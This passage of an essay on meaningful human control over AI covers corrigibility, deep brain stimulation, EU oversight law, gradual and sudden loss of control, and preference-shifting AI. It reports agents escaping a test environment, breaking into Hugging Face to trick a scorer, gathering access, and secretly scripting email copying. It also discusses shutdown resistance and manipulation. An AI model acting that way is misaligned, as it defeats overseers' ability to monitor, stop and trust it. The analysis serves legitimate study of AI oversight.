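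The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a human can be present without controlling anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the example of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The weapon would not fire without him, but he has neither the information nor the options to make a decision. Someone with more influence may still lack control if she does not understand what the system can do, or cannot respond properly under the circumstances.

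Their account sets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation, who understands what it can do and her own responsibility for it.

Neither condition specifies what the person in control must be made of. Tracking is a relation between what a machine does and the reasons people have, and it does not require anyone to operate the machine directly. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply it to cars that a human or a computer can drive. If the owner has drunk three glasses of wine, a car that drives itself home safely may track her reasons better than she would by driving.

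A machine inside a person can still fail to track her reasons. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a fictional patient, Cora, whose implant detects signs of depression and adjusts her mood automatically. At a funeral, Cora has good reason to be sad, but the implant measures her brain activity and has no information about the funeral, so it may cheer her up. Richter suggests asking the patient before the device acts, but admits that this is impractical if it acts several times a day.

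Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, holds, like Verbeek, that technologies influence the people who use them, and he finds a difficulty with both conditions for control. Tracking requires somebody to know which reasons are relevant, and no designer can foresee them all. Tracing is hard because it is unclear whether a designer should answer for something the product invited a user to do but did not force her to do. Kuilman does not conclude that control is impossible, but he wants rules about who ought to be responsible, in addition to facts about who caused or knew what, and he wants people to be able to contest a system throughout its life.

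A version of the miswired thermostat is a problem for tracking in particular. Suppose an AI system changes what its user wants and then gives her what she now wants. Its behaviour would pass any test that compared it with her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that only *relevant* reasons count, and that a reason the system planted is not relevant to whether she controls the system. This seems right, but it means that somebody has to find out where her reasons came from. The account of machines therefore also needs Fischer and Ravizza's concern with a person's history.

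### An AI that accepts correction

AI researchers have approached control by studying the machine. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its principal, the person or group it acts for, tries to correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues explain in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. But if it is rewarded for shutting down, it may try to get itself shut down, for instance by alarming the people in charge. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that tolerates correction, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and preserves their ability to correct it. None of the proposals they examined achieved all of this.

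A corrigible system needs a principal who can correct it, so the system and the principal must have separate roles. The definition applies whether the system is in a data centre or implanted in the principal's chest.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why a machine might leave its off switch alone. Suppose an assistant is considering a plan that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the assistant goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But if the user knows which kind of plan it is and the assistant lets her decide, she approves the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An assistant that aims to do what is best for her, but is uncertain what that is, should therefore let her decide.

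Asking her helps only because she knows something the assistant does not. If she has come to approve whatever it proposes, asking her is worth −2, the same as not asking. She still has the switch and is still clearly distinct from the assistant, but her approval no longer carries any information. This is presumably one reason Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out manipulation as well as disobedience.

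### Two patients and a writer

The difference between distinct parts and independent judgment is easiest to see in people with *deep brain stimulation*, a common treatment for Parkinson's disease and an experimental one for depression and anorexia. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them by wires under the skin to a pulse generator, typically in the chest. Pugh and colleagues explain that clinicians set the limits by radio, and the patient can change the settings within those limits using her own simpler programming device. Few machines are more physically integrated with their users, but a patient who can turn down the current when it bothers her still controls her stimulator in the ordinary sense of the word.

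She can keep this control even if the stimulator affects her mind, as a Dutch case discussed in *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) shows. Stimulation restored much of the movement of a man with Parkinson's disease, but it also made him manic and unable to make his own decisions. When the stimulator was off, the mania stopped but he could hardly move. He could live in a psychiatric ward with it on or in a nursing home with it off. His doctors switched it off before asking him which he wanted, and he chose to have it on.

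He may have chosen badly, but he made the choice himself after experiencing both conditions. Pugh emphasises that this was possible because people could start and stop the treatment's effects at will, whereas nobody can decide when a cold will go away. Pugh concedes that the treatment is not fully reversible. The electrodes can scar the brain, and one group of researchers found benefits that persisted after stimulation stopped in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years. If changes to a patient's judgment persisted in the same way, switching the device off would no longer let him judge the treatment independently of its effects.

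A brain stimulator could alter its user's wish to switch it off. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes an imaginary patient who consents to treatment and, while the current is on, welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. When the current stops, she is horrified by what happened to her and withdraws her consent. Giving her the controls would not establish what she wants, because stimulating a part of the brain involved in reward could make her continue the treatment whether or not she values the result.

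This patient could have the same kind of electrodes, generator and programmer as someone who controls her own stimulator without difficulty, and be just as distinct from the device. The only relevant difference is that this patient's current acts on the judgment she would use to make decisions about it. If two people can have the same hardware in the same places and only one of them is in control, then control must depend on something other than being physically separate from the device.

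Anorexia may also affect the patient's judgment, so we can't assume that the real patient is the one with the current off. Pugh and colleagues imagine a patient called Betty, who stops treatment because she regards anorexia as part of her identity. They describe philosophers who would accept her decision and others who would doubt that she is competent to make it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* similarly argues that depression undermines people's autonomy so badly that stimulation is more likely to restore it than to threaten it. The argument is largely philosophical, because few empirical studies had addressed the question.

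A patient's judgment can be independent of the stimulator without being competent. Betty's judgment is independent when the current is off, but her illness may make it poor. Turning the current on may improve her judgment and still leave it useless as a check on the stimulator. The Dutch patient, by contrast, was both independent and competent with the current off. Richter notes that it is unclear whether doctors should ask for consent with the stimulation on or off. He suggests that patients could leave instructions in advance for a state like the Dutch man's mania. But if a patient's personality merely changed, Richter thinks removing the device against her present wishes would be too intrusive, even if she had asked for this beforehand.

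In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers who develop these devices also raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One imagined a patient who would not mind a machine regulating a tremor, because "a tremor doesn't represent me", but might mind one regulating her mood.

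Suppose the woman who wrote to her city council now uses the assistant to check her letter as well as to write it. It drafts the letter, then writes in a review that the argument is sound and reflects her views. She reads the review, agrees with it and signs the letter. The assistant runs on a company's computers, so it is physically far more separate from her than the stimulator in the Dutch patient's chest was from him. Yet she has less control over the letter than he had over the stimulator.

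She is now like the miswired thermostat, because the letter and the standard for judging it come from the same source. Suppose one paragraph in ten contains a serious mistake, and a careful reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the reviewer's oversights are unrelated to the writer's, about one paragraph in a hundred goes out with a serious mistake. If the reviewer has exactly the writer's blind spots, one in ten still does, despite the signed review. Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. An assistant reviewing its own draft may well catch a misspelt name or wrong date but miss a slant that it shares with the draft.

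She can recover some independence without becoming any less of a hybrid. She could write down what she thinks before opening the assistant, or show the letter to her neighbour. She could even use a second AI system for the review, provided it doesn't have the same faults as the first. She can also leave the letter alone for a week, which would give her some independence much as a period without the current did for the Dutch patient.

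A defender could rewrite premise 3 to say that a controller's judgment must be independent of the thing she controls. This version is much more plausible, though independence comes in degrees and a person may need more of it to oversee a weapon than a spelling checker. But it no longer connects with premise 2, which was about what people are made of and formed by. It also implies only that a person whose judgment depends on her AI assistant lacks some control over that assistant for the time being, not that the idea of control is confused.

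### When a company can change part of someone's mind

If anything, the extended mind makes control over AI more important. Tesink and colleagues turn Clark and Chalmers' remark about interfering with a person's surroundings into an argument about the right to mental integrity, which protects people from others altering their minds without consent. They ask what would follow if the extended mind thesis were true, without defending it.

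Their argument starts from the claim, which hardly anyone disputes, that someone interferes with a person's mind if he deliberately changes her mental states by physically altering whatever they consist in. Most writers on the right against such interference assume that mental states always consist in something in the brain. But if Otto's belief about the museum consists partly in a page of his notebook, then a man who tears out that page just after Otto has said he wants to go there interferes with Otto's mind in the same sort of way as a surgeon who rearranges Inga's memories interferes with hers.

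Tesink and colleagues apply this to Patient R, a woman with epilepsy whose implant detected signs of a coming seizure and warned her. She wore it for several years and described new abilities to act that seemed inseparable from living with it. Then its manufacturer, for financial reasons, made her have it removed. Years later she was still suffering emotionally from the loss. If the implant had become part of her mind, the company made her have that part removed.

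Someone who rejects the idea of extended minds can still think that the company wronged her. Tesink and colleagues agree that even then, her suffering might be enough to infringe her right. If minds do extend beyond heads, the removal would itself infringe her right, before anyone had shown that it harmed her. They also accept the awkward consequence that prison could infringe the right in the same way as altering a prisoner's brain, because prisoners lose their phones. Some readers will take this as a reason to reform prisons, while others will doubt that phones are parts of minds.

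The argument also makes public control over AI harder to justify, which Tesink and colleagues do not discuss. If an AI model became part of the minds of a million users, a regulator who ordered the company to withdraw it as dangerous would be interfering with a million people. The regulator might be justified, as a court can be in ordering psychiatric treatment, but would need stronger reasons than for recalling an ordinary product.

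In all these cases, people disagree about who should control a device, and the disagreement makes sense even when the device is inside somebody. Pugh and colleagues define "brainjacking" as the unauthorised control of another person's brain implant. As of 2018, they knew of no attack on a deep brain stimulator, although attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers had been documented. The definition distinguishes people who may operate an implant from people who may not. If hybridity made control incoherent, a patient whose stimulator had been hacked would have no grounds for complaint.

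### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act also treats control as a matter of roles. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. She must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

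The AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI does not apply yet, although Lazaros and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the Act now mandates it. The requirement was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment entered into force six days before that date and postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

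Article 14 would disqualify the operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on, because he can't interpret anything or decide to disregard it. It works less well for an overseer whose own standards have shifted. Knowing about automation bias helps someone who would notice a mistake if she looked harder, but not the woman with the letter, who now agrees with the assistant. Warnings also did not help in the experiments on the death penalty and voting rights.

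The Act comes closest to requiring independent judgment in its rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is better protection than giving one person a warning, although two people who have used the same system for years may have learned the same habits from it. An ordinary writing assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses, so neither rule would normally cover the letter.

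Article 14 also mostly concerns a different person from the one Tesink and colleagues want to protect. Its overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system, and she monitors it on behalf of the applicants, pupils or patients it affects. The right to mental integrity would belong to the person whose mind includes the device. A stop button would not have helped Patient R, who wanted to keep her implant but could not prevent the company from ending its use.

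## Loss of control when humans and AI systems are closely coupled

A person and an AI system form a *coupled system* when each continually influences the other, so researchers can study them as one unit. Examples are the woman and her writing assistant, or a hospital's doctors and the software that sorts their patients. People in such a system can lose control of it suddenly or gradually.

### Sudden and gradual loss

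The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it concentrates on *active* loss. In a footnote, it sets aside *passive* loss, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), passive loss comes about when competition and trust lead people to hand important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions then become so complex or opaque that nobody can usefully intervene.

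People usually picture active loss of control as sudden, with a system acting against its instructions and people failing to stop it. Passive loss is gradual and leaves formal authority in place. A doctor may still overrule the software and a minister may still cancel the contract, but neither relies on their own judgement when doing so. Active loss could also be gradual if a system undermined its overseers over years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could give up control deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases.

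Researchers who study sudden loss of control look for the abilities and tendencies that a system would need to cause it. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies rated well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and they covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

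The evidence on gradual loss of control comes from more ordinary work, in which nobody took authority away from the people using AI. The International AI Safety Report cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI.

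### Losing what nobody fully had

One objection based on hybridity is that people never had the control they fear losing to AI, because nobody has ever commanded technology completely and from outside. Verbeek denies that any such outside position exists, and Clark denies that there is an inner executive who could occupy it.

The objection is right that nobody was ever sovereign. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues, and Uuk and colleagues repeat, that complete command over a machine is logically impossible. If someone orders a machine to disobey her, disobeying would also be doing what she said, so the machine can't follow the order completely. This kind of control is incoherent, but for a reason unrelated to hybridity.

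The paradox only affects total obedience. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how much the system interprets for itself. It may follow orders literally, apply common sense to them, work out what the person probably wants, or act without orders, doing what it believes people would approve of. A system that follows orders literally may do something disastrous that its user never meant. Giving it more freedom to interpret prevents some of these disasters but makes it harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues say that developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Reliability comes in degrees, so people can lose some control even if they never had complete control.

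The study of tumour detection shows how to describe a loss without assuming that people were once flawless or independent of technology. The doctors never found every tumour, and they were hybrids long before they used the AI system, because they had trained on textbooks and scanners. The researchers only had to compare how well the doctors did at two different times. Their result concerns skill rather than control, but a doctor who can't spot a tumour by herself is poorly placed to overrule software that has missed it.

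Control over an AI system can be compared over time in much the same way. Let d be the share of the system's serious mistakes that its overseers notice, and r the share of those that they can stop or reverse. The share they actually correct is then

c = d × r

Suppose that in January the overseers notice 80 of every 100 mistakes and can reverse three-quarters of those, so they correct 60. In a gradual loss of control, they grow used to the system and by December notice only 50. They can still reverse three-quarters of the mistakes they notice, but they now correct only about 38. In a sudden loss, they might still notice 80 but be able to reverse only one in ten, so they would correct 8. Both losses are real, even though the overseers never corrected all 100 mistakes.

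The formula treats all mistakes as equally important. An overseer whose standards have drifted towards the system's can't estimate d, so someone outside the coupled system has to. The formula also leaves out the possibility that people gain control over one thing as they lose it over another. A hospital that finds more tumours with AI has more control over cancer, even if its doctors have less control over the software. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how often the software fails and what happens when it does.

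### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, jointly investigated it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

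No user wanted the agents to do that. Their aims grew out of a test set by OpenAI's staff, but the staff were trying to measure what the models could do, and tricking the scorer defeats that purpose. The agents were also not extending anyone's mind in the way that Otto's notebook extends his. Nobody was consulting them about Hugging Face, and for several days nobody at OpenAI knew what they were doing there. The hybridity argument requires that the agents constituted a person, and it is hard to say who that person would be.

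The agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company discovered through a security alert. A defender might say that the agents were part of OpenAI, itself a coupled system of staff and machines, so the break-in was a malfunction inside a hybrid. That description is possible, but it doesn't help the argument, because the staff wanted the agents to stop even if both belonged to a larger whole.

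People disagree about whether this was a loss of control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The article also reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI considers control lost when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard OpenAI lost control for at least some days, since the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The incident probably does not meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents.

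OpenAI stopped much more afterwards. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. OpenAI also says it paused its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before it resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

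These pauses show that people could still intervene. In the formula's terms, r was high once they knew what was happening, and d was the weak point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the authority to stop the tests but let them continue. This looks a little like gradual loss, although the reported cause is poor communication between people rather than too much trust in AI.

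News since October points to the same weakness. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood described several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general sued the company two days earlier, alleging at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

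So the pauses are good evidence about systems that people know are misbehaving and that do not block a shutdown. They are much weaker evidence about a system that hides what it does, or one that people depend on too much to switch off.

OpenAI's overseers also rely on AI. Before resuming training, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its new test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. It is also spending more on automated monitoring of what its agents write as they reason, which is sensible because no human could read so much text in time. But the people who decide whether to stop an agent then learn what it is doing partly from other AI systems. Although the agents at Hugging Face were separate from their overseers, the overseers are becoming more closely coupled to the AI systems they use for monitoring.

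### When the person is the component

Otto's notebook is part of a person's thinking. Smart calls the reverse case, in which a person becomes part of a machine's processing, *human-extended machine cognition*. Many people had already taken part in something like it when he called it an "entirely new form of cognitive extension" in 2017. Websites used to make visitors type distorted words to prove that they were human. Some were words from scanned books that software had failed to read, so by typing them, visitors briefly became part of the system that digitised the books.

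Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to assess claims and requires a human to sign each decision. A clerk receives 300 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. The system sends her a summary and a recommendation, and she clicks to approve or refuse the claim. Formally, she makes the decision with the system's advice, but in practice she may only be signing what it recommends.

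It is unclear how to decide whether the person or the system is at the centre. The amount of work each does can't settle it, because a calculator does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic and is still her tool. For Clark, human thinking is organism-centred because the organism recruits the tools, whereas in the insurance office the system recruits the clerk. But recruiting people isn't enough to put a system at the centre. The software that showed people distorted words also recruited them, but the books were for the use of the people who ran it, and they could have told it to do something else.

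A better test is whose aims the process serves and who can change them. If the clerk's refusal to sign holds up the decision, and repeated refusals lead someone to correct the system, she directs part of the process, however little of the work she does. If the software simply passes the claim to other clerks until one of them signs, her refusal has no effect. She then has no control, even if her judgement is excellent and owes nothing to AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the software here does not respond to hers.

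Even so, the clerk's loss of control need not be a loss of *human* control. Her managers may have designed the office this way and be able to change it tomorrow. In that case they are at the centre, she is a component, and her complaint is against them, as Haraway would expect. Human control is lost only if everyone above her is in the same position. This could happen if the managers judged the system by reports it writes about itself, and the directors approved whatever the managers passed on. Nobody could then change what the company was doing, even though each of them had a button to press.

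This can happen without a machine taking over. The claims system may have no aims beyond processing the next claim. If a driver falls asleep on a motorway, the car is out of control, but it hasn't seized control from him. A coupled system can similarly end up with no one in control, which is easy to miss for anyone watching for an AI that seizes it.

### Would merging with AI help?

Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation argues in *Instrumental succession* (2026) that control is already passing to AI gradually, and that people should respond by merging with it. He starts from an older worry, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. They argued that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would try to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these things help with most goals.

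Estep replies that today's leading models have no fixed goal. They serve whatever goals their users bring, and contain goals "as a river contains water". But the companies that own the models already protect them, improve them, and gather money and computing power for them, which is most of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI to do for itself. As the companies hand more of this work to the models, the models take over decisions about their own development without having to seize control. Estep compares this to training a self-driving car that has a steering wheel and pedals. The human does all the driving at first, and the software gradually learns to do more, until the human's controls no longer work.

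Estep's main evidence is from Anthropic, where the AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. The figure is Anthropic's own, and writing most of the code is different from deciding what it should do. By the insurance clerk test, the engineers are still at the centre as long as their reviews can change the result. Estep's concern that they may soon be unable to review the work properly seems reasonable.

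Estep published his paper on 25 August 2026. The next day, OpenAI reported that some agents in the July incident had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Estep mainly expects companies to do this for AI systems, but here the agents did it themselves. He thinks that when AI systems seem to protect themselves, they are probably imitating human behaviour in their training data. That may be true of these agents too, but they still broke into Hugging Face's systems. Estep accepts that his account does not rule out a hostile takeover, so even if he is right about gradual loss of control, people still have to guard against sudden loss.

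His case for merger begins, much like the hybridity argument, with an objection to treating AI and humanity as "distinct entities whose interests may or may not align". He argues that language models are built from human thought and are "already constituted by" human patterns of thinking and valuing. He calls this an early stage of merger. He wants people to continue it deliberately, with AI systems helping to design the means, as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. The resulting hybrids might represent one person or a group of any size, and they need not look human.

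"Merger" can mean that companies have trained models on human writing, which is already true, or that a person and an AI system become one being, as Estep hopes. The first sense is too broad, since it would also mean that people have merged with libraries, which contain human thought too. That kind of merger also gives little protection, because OpenAI's agents ran on models of the same general kind and still broke into Hugging Face. If merger is to keep people safe, it has to be the closer kind that Estep describes.

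Merging people with AI systems is attractive because it might remove the conflict of interest between them. A being that includes a person has a reason to look after her, just as people look after their hands. But people also remove parts of their bodies they don't need, such as wisdom teeth. Whether a merged being protected its human part would depend on how much it needed that part, or on how much say the part had in its decisions.

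Estep expects AI to surpass people in virtually every activity they find fulfilling, and potentially to be far faster than human minds. The human part of a merged being would then be slow and seldom useful. If the being had to compete with others, it would do better by consulting its human part less often. On Estep's account, the same pressure is now moving decisions from engineers to models, and merger does nothing to relieve it. The succession would continue inside the merged being, where outsiders would find it harder to see.

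The designers could try to prevent this by giving the human part a veto. For the veto to work, the human part would have to understand what the machine part was about to do, judge it independently and be able to stop it. Human control over AI already requires the same things, so a merger that kept the person in charge would depend on a solution to the problem of control and could not be a substitute for one.

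Merging with AI would also make mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI could quarantine a dangerous model because the model wasn't part of a person. If it had been half of someone's mind, quarantining it would have injured her, and she might well have refused. People who had not merged would have to live alongside her and would want a way to stop her if the machine half went wrong.

Estep also suggests that it may be most rational to help all the major AI systems merge into one coordinated global system, which would end the competition between them. That would remove one source of pressure to hand over decisions, but it would also remove a safeguard, because people could no longer use one company's system to check another's.

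Estep doesn't claim to have solved these problems. He says "perhaps the most important question" facing humanity is whether people could have a meaningful part in a merged system. For now, he recommends keeping humans in the loop while AI improves itself, and moving them out of particular oversight roles only gradually, with meaningful oversight of the whole system. He also describes agency as passing from humans to AI. Both the recommendation and the description treat humans and AI as distinct, which is the mistake he says the usual account of alignment makes.

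## Preserving human values that technology keeps changing

People could keep the power to stop every AI system and still come to want different things because of the systems they use. Whether that would count as failing to preserve human values depends on what "preserve" means. Technologies have changed what people value many times, and few people would reverse all of those changes, although the word "preserve" suggests that the values already exist and only need protecting.

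### From the pill to Google Glass

The usual example of a technology changing moral values is the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. Fear of pregnancy had been one of the main reasons for condemning sex outside marriage. The pill weakened that reason, and people who kept the old rule had to defend it on other grounds. Philosophers of technology also argue that the pill made homosexuality easier to accept by separating sex from reproduction, although nobody developed it for that purpose. Like ultrasound, the pill brought a new responsibility as well as a new choice, since an unplanned pregnancy could now look like carelessness.

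The pill helped change sexual morality in the 1960s, but in the same years more women were going to university, legislators were rewriting family law, and feminists were campaigning. No experiment can show how much of the change was due to the pill.

Part of the explanation is that new technologies make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and create new possibilities. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) therefore conclude in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no technology used on a large scale is value-neutral. Their point is about what people can do and are likely to pursue. Values themselves change when people also begin to judge these options differently, as when a daughter sees nothing wrong with a life her mother would have been ashamed to live.

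Olya Kudina and Verbeek tried to observe such a change at an early stage in *Ethics from Within* (2019). They studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, which Google began selling to selected testers in 2013. Glass raised questions that older ideas about privacy hardly covered, such as whether someone across a café table may film a conversation without lifting a hand. The study examined how people gave privacy new meanings as they argued about the device.

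Collingridge's dilemma is that people can steer a technology easily only before they know its effects. The dilemma is harder if the technology also changes values, because early on nobody knows by what standards people will later judge it. In response, Kudina and Verbeek suggest watching how people's standards begin to shift when a device is new, which gives modest warning. The method is limited because people who comment online are not typical of the public. Most of the commenters had probably never worn Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in 2015, and their early reactions to it may not have lasted.

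The pill changed how seriously people took an existing rule, whereas Glass called into question what the word "privacy" covers. A change of meaning is harder to detect, because someone may say in a survey that privacy is "very important" to them both before and after their idea of it has changed.

### Two ways to close a gap

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who rely on a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make certain that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Gabriel and Ghazavi quote this warning as an early statement of the alignment problem. It is good advice for a machine that does not affect our desires. But if the machine helps to form them, its purpose can be made to match ours by changing either the machine or us.

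The usual definition of alignment doesn't distinguish between a system that learns what people want and one that changes what they want. A film service could satisfy its customers equally well by learning what they like or by training them to like whatever is cheap to license.

Anyone who wants to preserve human values while letting them develop has to say which changes are acceptable. Holding AI systems to values fixed in advance would leave no room for development. A powerful system that had permanently adopted the sexual morality of 1955, for example, would have treated later changes in sexual morality as damage to repair. Accepting whatever values people end up with would mean approving of any manipulation that succeeded in changing them.

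### Which Alice should an assistant serve?

By 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He later co-wrote *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which gave the problem a general mathematical form.

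They begin with a woman called Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first gave the instruction.

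Researchers commonly describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each step a number, and the system tries to maximize the total. The function stays fixed, which amounts to assuming that the person judging the system never changes.

Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can now change the person as well as the world, so the next step depends on both:

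T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given their previous states and the system's action. The total reward depends on which version of the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by the standards of every version she could become.

In their simplest case, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob now rates exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will do better by converting him, even if it has no hidden motive.

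Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up | Accepts any influence she approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early views and make her later self miserable |
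| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May permit hardly any action |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
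| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree.

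Initial reward can go wrong in two ways, even though it looks like the safest option. A therapy chatbot that held to a client's first preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Serving someone's initial values could also drive him away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant serving his original ambition could motivate him to become a poet, and would then keep him at work he had come to loathe.

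Shortening the period over which a system adds up rewards does not solve the problem either. It prevents influence that is rewarded only later, such as converting Bob. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and damages the user's trust later, so only a system that counts later rewards has an incentive to avoid it.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the strictest of the eight. It allows the system to influence a person only if every version of her that the system could bring about would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system must leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule will often be too cautious to be useful, and they don't think any neat solution exists.

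The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows a person's preferences and how these will change. No real system knows this, but the assumption makes the result stronger, because more data about Alice would not settle which of her changing preferences the system should serve.

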